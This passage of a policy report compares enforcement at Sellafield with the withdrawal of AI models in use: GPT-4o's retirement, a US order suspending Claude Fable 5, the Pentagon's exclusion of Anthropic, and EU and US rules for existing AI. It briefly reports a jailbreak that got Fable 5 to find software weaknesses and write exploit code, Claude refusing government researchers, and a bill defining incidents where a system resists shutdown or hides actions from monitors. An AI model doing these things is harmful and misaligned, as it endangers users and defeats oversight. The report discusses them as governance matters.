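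The £332,500 fine was also tiny compared with the site's budget. At its 2012 rate of revenue, Sellafield Ltd took in that much in under two hours. Spending has probably risen since, which would make the fine an even smaller share of the budget.

Courts have imposed similar fines on the company for accidents to single workers. It paid £320,000 after an electrician suffered burns in April 2020 (ONR, *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty following electrical safety incident*, 2020) and £400,000 after a maintenance fitter seriously injured their back in a fall from a ladder (ONR, *Sellafield Ltd fined after worker scaffolding ladder fall*, 2023). The fine for four years of weak cyber security was smaller than the fine for the ladder fall, partly because courts give weight to actual harm.

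Fines elsewhere in the industry can be lower. In November 2026 magistrates fined Urenco ChemPlants £50,000 and its contractor Babcock £90,000 after a container weighing at least 11 tonnes fell from a forklift truck and spilled radioactive uranium oxide. No one was injured, which an ONR official put "down to luck rather than good safety management" (Phillips and Horsburgh, 2026, *Firms fined after radioactive spill at nuclear site*).

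In 2014 the Court of Appeal warned Sellafield Ltd that if its £700,000 fine did not bring about reform, the sentence for any further culpable failure would have to reflect that. The company's fines in 2020, 2023 and 2024 were all smaller. The offences were different, so this does not prove that judges were lenient towards a public body, but repeated convictions have not led to steadily larger penalties.

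### Attention levels and regulatory issues

ONR also has tools that work through scrutiny and reputation. It gives each site a regulatory attention level of routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. A site such as Sellafield can have different levels for different subjects and buildings. A higher level brings more inspections and an agreed plan for returning to routine. For cyber security, ONR set Sellafield Ltd seven outcomes to achieve before it would consider lowering the level.

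ONR publishes the levels, so ministers, MPs and the NDA can press managers about them. ONR also recovers the cost of its work from operators, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). More attention presumably means a larger bill, although at Sellafield the public ultimately pays that too.

Regulatory issues are more specific. Each one formally records a shortfall, with a level showing its importance, and ONR tracks it until the operator has fixed it. ONR had a Level 1 issue open on leadership, governance and decision-making at Devonport Royal Dockyard, where the navy's submarines are maintained. Once ONR closed the issue, it could reduce its oversight. It also gave permission for two submarines to dock ahead of the required dates. An operator can therefore gain something it wants by resolving its issues, which a fine cannot offer.

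These tools are less effective when an operator cannot improve its rating through its own work. ONR, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Sellafield and the ONR's red lights*, says the most hazardous ponds and silos will stay under significantly enhanced attention "for many years to come". The level partly reflects how dangerous the buildings are, so good management alone will not lower it soon. Managers have more to gain in security, where better work can lower the attention level within a couple of years.

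Another difficulty is that ONR's performance targets in its 2025/26 plan include securing improvements at sites under higher attention or helping them return promptly to routine attention. ONR lists its reduced attention to Sellafield's cyber security among its own highlights of the year, as it does the first retrievals from the ponds and silos. Outsiders therefore have to trust that it lowers a site's attention level only when the operator has earned it.

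### Sellafield's ratings up to 2026

The levels at Sellafield have moved differently from subject to subject.

| Subject | Most recent level | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Routine | Down from a higher level in November 2024 |
| Cyber security | Enhanced | Down from significantly enhanced after an assessment in November 2025 |
| Learning from incidents | Enhanced, as of December 2025 | Three amber inspection ratings that month |
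| Laboratory and analytical services | Significantly enhanced | Raised in 2024/25, with remaining work on track |
| Legacy ponds and silos | Significantly enhanced | No change |

Physical security improved first. ONR inspected it regularly for two years, the company completed major upgrades, and the site passed a demanding exercise that tested its physical and cyber defences. Paul Dicks, an ONR director, credited the improvement to ONR's "enabling approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Watchdog approves Sellafield physical security, but warns about cyber*. By then, a month after the sentence, cyber security was still at ONR's highest level of attention.

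A year later, in November 2025, ONR assessed the company's progress on the seven outcomes and lowered the level of regulatory attention by one step. ONR and Sellafield Ltd agreed five more outcomes, which the company has two years to deliver before it can return to routine attention.

The company's record on learning from incidents is worse. In December 2025 an inspector examined four events that had caused no serious harm but could easily have. The inspector reports in ONR's *Sellafield - Inspection ID: 53287* that the company had investigated only two of them, and only one with a method suitable for finding the root cause. Neither investigation led to changes across the company. Sellafield Ltd had no established way to identify such near misses in nuclear and radiological safety. Its guidance on grading incident reports was unworkable, so staff routinely departed from it. The inspector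 praised the skills of the staff who grade the reports and judged that the problems did not materially increase the risk at the time. ONR followed up with an enforcement letter in January 2026.

This finding and the green rating at the storage pond two months later, when another inspector concluded that the company had learned the lessons of the fire alarm notice, can both be true. At the pond, ONR had identified the fault, set a deadline and come back to check, whereas with near misses the company has to notice the warning and trace its cause without ONR's help. The December inspection covered only four events, but its findings would help explain why damaged lead sheets could go unrepaired at several places until workers at the pond noticed the problem.

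### Did the prosecution improve cyber security?

The sequence of events offers some support for using prosecution. Paul Fyfe of ONR said after the sentence that the company had long known about its failings but had not responded effectively to ONR's interventions and guidance. Within 13 months of the fine, ONR judged that cyber security had improved enough to lower the attention level.

But much of the improvement came earlier. On the day of the sentence, Fyfe said that ONR had already seen progress over the previous year, under new leadership and with more resources. That year began several months before ONR announced the prosecution. The defence told the court that the company had changed its IT management and built a secure data centre for sensitive information, according to ITPro's *A "disaster waiting to happen"*. ONR had also made cyber security a priority across the industry in 2022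 and raised it with company boards, so Sellafield Ltd would have faced more pressure to improve even without the prosecution.

These causes are hard to separate. The company may have replaced managers and found money because it knew ONR was investigating, or new managers may have come for other reasons and started fixing the problems they discovered. The chief executive, Euan Hutton, apologised to the court for failures spanning years. A public conviction gives new leaders a strong argument for spending money on security, whatever the size of the fine.

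The nearest comparison is physical security, which ONR regulated at the same site over much of the same period. It returned to routine regulatory attention without a prosecution, a year before cyber security had moved down even one level. This suggests close attention and investment can be enough. The comparison is imperfect, because physical defences may be easier to upgrade than an old computer network, and the managers responsible for them could see what was happening to their colleagues in IT.

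## Three attempts to withdraw an AI model already in use

Nobody knows what would happen if ONR ordered Sellafield to close. There is more evidence about AI models, because companies and governments have withdrawn some while people were using them. OpenAI twice removed a popular model from ChatGPT. The US government made the AI company Anthropic suspend its newest model three days after launch. The government had earlier told its agencies to stop using all Anthropic products. Access often ended within hours, but several of these decisions did not last.

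### GPT-4o and the Keep4o protest

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back. It later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the protest, records that OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 29 January 2026 and retired it on 13 February.

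Between the two removals, OpenAI changed what users got when they selected GPT-4o. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. Some protesters objected to this as much as to the retirement. A company can therefore partially withdraw a model while still listing it as an option.

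Developers, who reach OpenAI's models through their own software, kept more access than ordinary users. But on 17 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version for developers dates from November 2024, so even a technically skilled user could not recover the model as it was in its last year.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from the social network X, dated between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, then sorted them by theme, reason and demand, using categories Wu had defined. It classified 57,419 of them; the rest were too unclear.

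About 40% of the classified posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Another reason, given by 11%, was personal support with tasks such as work or study, or a shared history of working with the model. A post could count under two reasons.

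The demands were broader than the hashtag suggests. Only a fifth of the classified posts asked OpenAI to restore or keep the model. Slightly more asked the company to explain and answer for its decisions, and about 6% asked for fairer notice, more help with switching or better alternatives. Only 311 posts asked for compensation or similar redress, and 2% were mainly about what to switch to.

These figures are provisional. Wu works alone and has so far tested only the sorting of reasons, not the themes or demands. Five AI models and one other person reclassified a sample of 200 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the person and the majority of the models scored between 0.52 and 0.80 on the six main reasons.

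The study also cannot show how many people the retirement affected. The posts came from 6,270 accounts on one network, all using one hashtag, and averaged about ten per account. This count leaves out people who relied on GPT-4o but did not protest publicly, and it includes people who were only annoyed. The posts had 58 million views in total, but many of those may have come from the same followers.

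Wu studied what people wrote and did not assess their mental state, so it remains unclear whether losing the model seriously harmed anyone. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an earlier study of the same protest, also found both practical and emotional causes. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, while others had bonded with it and felt grief and betrayal when it was removed. The study found that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a protest.

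Users often complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by comparing several generations of GPT models and found that their empathy had not changed. The paper suggests that the protest was closer to grief over a lost attachment than to a sober judgement about lost abilities. If so, a successor with all of GPT-4o's abilities would still not have satisfied these users. The essay on unplugging AI had predicted that emotional attachment might matter as much as economic reliance.

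Users' attachment to the model also makes it harder to judge what OpenAI should have done. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The people who suffered most from GPT-4o's retirement may therefore overlap with those whose reliance on it OpenAI considered unhealthy. Keeping the model might have prolonged that reliance, and removing it caused distress, yet OpenAI gave only 15 days' final notice.

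OpenAI did not reverse the retirement the second time, although protest posts on X peaked around the February date. The volume of protest therefore does not explain why OpenAI gave way in August but not in February. One difference is that by February users had had about six more months to try the newer models while the old one was still available.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released an AI model called Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems against attack.

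At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that day. By contrast, the regulator at Sellafield could cap the production of hot liquid waste and leave the cooling running.

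The Department of Commerce issued the order, as McCann reported in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). The order was based on American export control law, which can treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic said the government had cited "national security authorities", but did not name the regulation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to advanced AI.

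The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software weaknesses. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness.

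Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. In its tests, less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same weaknesses, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If these results are right, the suspension took away very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published the evidence it acted on. Anthropic also says that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

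### What customers did and how access returned

The suspension broke software that developers had connected to Fable 5 that week. devtake's blog post *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reported that requests were already failing and that nobody knew when the model would return. It advised developers to switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, older Claude models that the order did not affect, and to keep another company's model tested and ready as a fallback. The advice is sound, but it does not show how many customers had a fallback.

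Customers also had to plan around false reports. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) corrected its claim that Fable 5 had returned around 18 or 19 June. Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but they had only had access to it for three days. That is too short for a business to dismiss staff or forget how to work without it. The suspension is therefore good evidence of how fast a company can turn off a model, but weak evidence about dependence.

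The government allowed a set of American organisations to resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Customers who used Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so legitimate users bear part of the burden of the settlement.

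Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and computing power for government tests. It presented these as voluntary commitments that partly continued earlier work, so it is unclear which of them, if any, the government required in return for lifting the order. The company is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools. By that criterion, the Amazon finding would presumably have scored low.

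Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model, but wanted a transparent statutory process to govern its use. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, AI companies could release almost nothing new. ONR's enforcement letters set out the legal duty at issue, whereas Anthropic received an order with immediate effect and had to work out for itself what evidence the order was based on.

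### The order to stop using Claude

The government's dispute with Anthropic began before Fable 5 existed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

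On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either dangerous or indispensable. He also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

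Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but allowed six months for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Pentagon made its formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

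Civilian agencies moved much faster. On the day of the president's order, the agency that manages federal staff blocked Claude, and the government's central purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American counterpart of ONR, rejected a request to use a Claude model. The agency in charge of American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

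Some agencies acted before they knew what they were using Claude for. Three days after the president's order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An organisation with a tested fallback would have done both before deciding to stop using Claude.

Many private contractors also began to assess how much they relied on Claude, and some looked for ways to stop using it. One firm with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work in less than four weeks, before a judge intervened on 26 March. Trade associations told the court that members were losing contracts and having to redesign products because Claude had helped to make them.

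### Who could switch it off

Anthropic controlled Fable 5 when it suspended access to the model, but it had little control over the Claude models used at the Pentagon. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not see the requests, change the model or shut it down. A new version had to replace the old one entirely, after outside testing. Anthropic had set restrictions in its contracts but had no technical means to enforce them.

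This weakened the Pentagon's case for treating Anthropic as a danger. An internal memo had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could reach an installed model, but it still argued that the company might alter a model before delivering it.

It also meant that the Pentagon did not depend on Anthropic's goodwill day to day and could keep running the versions it had while it looked for a replacement. The president threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate, although the company had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

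### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the order in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers similar risks from "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first law on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. She left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August, six months after the order, she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. The Pentagon had to consider less drastic measures before designating a company, but the record contained no evidence that it had considered any.

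Lin relied partly on the government's conduct. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the Pentagon official who had written the warning memo emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was an unacceptable threat.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under the second law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and did not want judges to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

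The majority held that the second law does not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one government agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation, and the court found this reasonable.

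Both parts of that evidence can be disputed. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin recorded as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the operation.

Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws, but they differ on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the Pentagon was retaliating against public criticism. The appeals court found that the designation was unrelated to Anthropic's public advocacy and resulted from its refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

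### Use that continued

The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The order's six-month period allowed this. Still, the use shows that the military found Claude useful enough to keep in a war while calling Anthropic a threat.

The government was also adopting newer Anthropic technology. In April the company announced an earlier model in the Mythos line for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began to deploy it around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks before. By then Lin's March injunction had lifted the wider ban, but the Pentagon's other designation was still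 in force.

According to Mondaq, the Pentagon's deadline for ending all activities that involved Anthropic was 30 September, about a month after the 180 days would have ended. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the official who had written the warning memo, said in an interview that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the uses Anthropic forbids. This does not rule out other uses, such as office work or cyber defence, or clearly confirm that the phase-out is complete.

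By late November 2026, the California injunction still protected Anthropic from the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon could keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advised contractors to treat the restriction as an active requirement. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it had overturned similar rulings before.

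Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report that relies on Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has established the sum. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November. Smaller contractors that had built Claude into their products had fewer resources, and had to follow rules that changed with each ruling.

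### How quickly users could switch

The time it takes to end access differs from the time it takes users to replace what they have lost.

| Withdrawal | Time allowed before access ended | Nearest substitute | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None after its successor's launch | GPT-5 | OpenAI restored it |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer OpenAI models | The retirement held |
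| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | It returned after 19 days |
| Claude at civilian agencies, from February 2026 | None, though some took days | Rival companies' models | A court blocked the ban after 27 days |
| Claude at the Pentagon, from February 2026 | About six months | Rival companies' models | The exclusion stood in late November |

There is much less evidence on replacement. Developers who had used Fable 5 for three days could probably return easily to an older model from the same company. The contractor that used a model for its Food and Drug Administration work switched to another within four weeks, but the court record has no information on how well the replacement worked. The blocked government accounts show only that officials can obey an order quickly. To know whether switching worked, someone would have to compare the quality of an agency's work, delays,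 errors and costs before and after the ban.

The Pentagon's six months is the closest thing to a user's own estimate of how long it needed. That may be too long, since officials had reason to leave a margin, or too short, given the later deadline and the remaining ambiguity about use. Civilian agencies got no such period, which suggests that the White House thought the military relied on Claude more than those agencies did.

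Users had alternatives in each of these cases. OpenAI offered a newer model, Anthropic's older ones stayed available, and the agencies could buy from other companies. Each order also applied to only one model or supplier. If a government had to withdraw every leading model at once because they shared a flaw, switching suppliers would not solve the problem.

The cases also provide little evidence about lost skills. Fable 5 was too new for people to have forgotten how to work without it, and Wu's study did not examine what users could still do by themselves. None of the cases documents what happens when a service that lives depend on is shut down. The Pentagon gave itself six months to withdraw Claude, even though it had other suppliers and could keep running the versions it already had. An organisation with neither advantage would probably need longer.

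## Laws for AI systems already in use

Sellafield's oldest silo was already taking in waste when Britain set up its nuclear inspectorate. The law did not exempt the building, which has the same ALARP duty as any other nuclear site. Similarly, banks, hospitals and governments were using AI systems before most of the rules for them took effect. The European Union has exempted many of these systems until somebody redesigns them. The US government told its agencies to bring their existing systems up to standard within a year or stop using them.

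### Europe's exemption for older systems

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Its most demanding rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, has to manage its risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

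If a high-risk system is on the market before these rules start, Article 111 of the Act applies them to it only once its design changes significantly. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

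The cut-off for the exemption also moved. It used to be 2 August 2026 for both groups, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which shows the old and new wording side by side. Companies gained 16 more months to launch an exempt system in the first group and 24 more in the second. A system launched in that time can stay outside the rules even after they start, for as long as its design stays the same.

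The amendment also clarified that a system counts as already on the market if at least one unit of it is. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to meet all of them.

| AI already in use | On the market before | What the Act requires |
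|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 | No high-risk duties until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | No high-risk duties until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk and intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and borders | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |
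| General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Marking their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The Act's outright bans apply to AI systems of any age. They include a new ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Data protection and discrimination law also apply to old systems.

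The 2030 deadline for public authorities stayed the same when the other dates moved. Under the original text, authorities had four years after the rules began to apply to bring their existing systems into compliance. They now have 32 months, or 24 if the system is part of a regulated product.

Much depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page *Article 111*, covers changes in "design or intended purpose", but the binding article mentions only design. The preamble also treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment of the system. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment, so there may be nothing to compare a change with.

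A system can also become more capable without a new design. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the legal thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model attaches a duty to running the finished model. But a model may do better when it can attempt a problem several times or use tools and a memory. In Ansari's illustrative example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ computing operations of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers. The second figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk. This suggests that an old system could become more capable than its exemption assumed, even if its design stayed the same.

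### A year to comply or stop

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the American rule for federal agencies' use of both new and existing AI. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the memo on 3 April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services.

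The memo gave agencies 365 days to document seven safeguards for each high-impact use: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. If a use falls short, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact rules.

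An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground comes close to describing an entrenched system. The officer must make the decision personally, give written reasons and confirm each waiver every year. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also tells agencies to provide information about their waivers.

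The AI risk management deadline for federal agencies was 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and identified one waiver, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos, an Energy Department laboratory, from independent review. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

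This survey therefore found one waiver on the public record, but the total is unknown. FedScoop described the department as one of the only agencies with a waiver in use, but the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's missing inventory is an important gap because the department uses a face recognition app in law enforcement operations.

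Agencies mostly dealt with the deadline in other ways. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, some of which help staff review breast exams and colonoscopies. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department paused or ended any use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, though its own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished.

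Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Energy Department decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at another laboratory were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system. This may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a system is also easier than getting a waiver, because the agency doesn't have to apply the safeguards or complete an annual confirmation.

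The small number of waivers has at least two possible explanations. Agencies may have had few systems that were both below standard and hard to give up, which would be good news. Or they may have relabelled or under-reported the difficult ones. The memo leaves these judgements to the agencies that want to use the AI, and there is little outside checking apart from the reports to OMB. By contrast, ONR does not let Sellafield Ltd decide whether a building is hazardous enough for nuclear rules to apply.

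### Fairness, continuity and early launches

The AI Act's preamble gives three reasons for exempting older systems: legal certainty, time to adapt, and avoiding disruption to the market, including for people who use the systems. All three have some merit. A company that obeyed the law when it launched a product can reasonably complain if a later law makes the product illegal. A hospital that relies on an older diagnostic program may have no replacement ready. While the technical standards were late, providers also could not know exactly what compliance would involve.

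These are good arguments for giving older systems more time, but not for exempting them indefinitely. The EU sets a final date for public authorities' systems but not for a private employer's hiring software. If continuity were decisive, public services would have one of the strongest claims to a permanent exemption, since people often cannot get them elsewhere. The better reason for the difference is that public bodies hold power over people, but employers do too.

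An open-ended exemption also gives companies an incentive to launch early, perhaps before a product is ready, and then avoid changing it. A provider that finds a serious weakness may hesitate to redesign the system if the new design would have to meet all the rules. Newer competitors have to pay for testing and documentation that the older product never needed. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, an operator has to review its safety cases periodically even if nothing has changed.

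How much the exemption matters depends on how long AI products last. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for less than two years, the time older general-purpose models have to comply. Better systems will replace many of the exempt ones. The exemption is more likely to outlast its purpose in products such as medical devices, which hospitals may keep for a decade or more.

Regulators will find it hard to tell whether companies are rushing to beat the cut-off. An exempt provider has no duty under the Act to register its system, so regulators may not know how many exempt systems exist or where people use them. At Sellafield, poor records of what went into the old buildings made the buildings harder to deal with decades later. A simple register of exempt systems would cost far less than full compliance and at least show regulators what is in use.

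### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to meet these duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power applies to the model, whatever product contains it.

The Commission would normally take several steps before that point. It can demand documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model, including through direct access to it. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a danger. The office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can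 make the offer binding and close the matter.

The Act uses the word "request" for the final step, but a provider that refuses can face a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission does not appear to have used its power to restrict or recall a model in the first four months it held it, up to December 2026. This is unsurprising, because the procedure takes time and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which weakens any case against their providers before then.

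The July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office separate powers over some finished products. The office now supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, except in areas such as regulated products and policing, as well as systems that are part of very large online platforms. It can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems, have a system withdrawn, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the company in the example. It must give a company its preliminary findings before ruling that the company has broken the Act, and must tell a country's national authority before taking a system off the market there.

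These procedures are slower than the American order that ended access to Claude Fable 5 within hours, and they give companies much more opportunity to reply. Neither requires customers to prepare for losing the model.

### Kill switches in Washington and London

The US government used export controls against Fable 5 because there was no law written for the purpose. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to create an explicit shutdown power, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor.

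The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off all users or selected accounts, and shut it down entirely. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. They also include cases where a system interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides what it is doing from a monitoring mechanism or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

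A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose 3% of it in 30 days, which equals the EU's maximum fine for a model provider.

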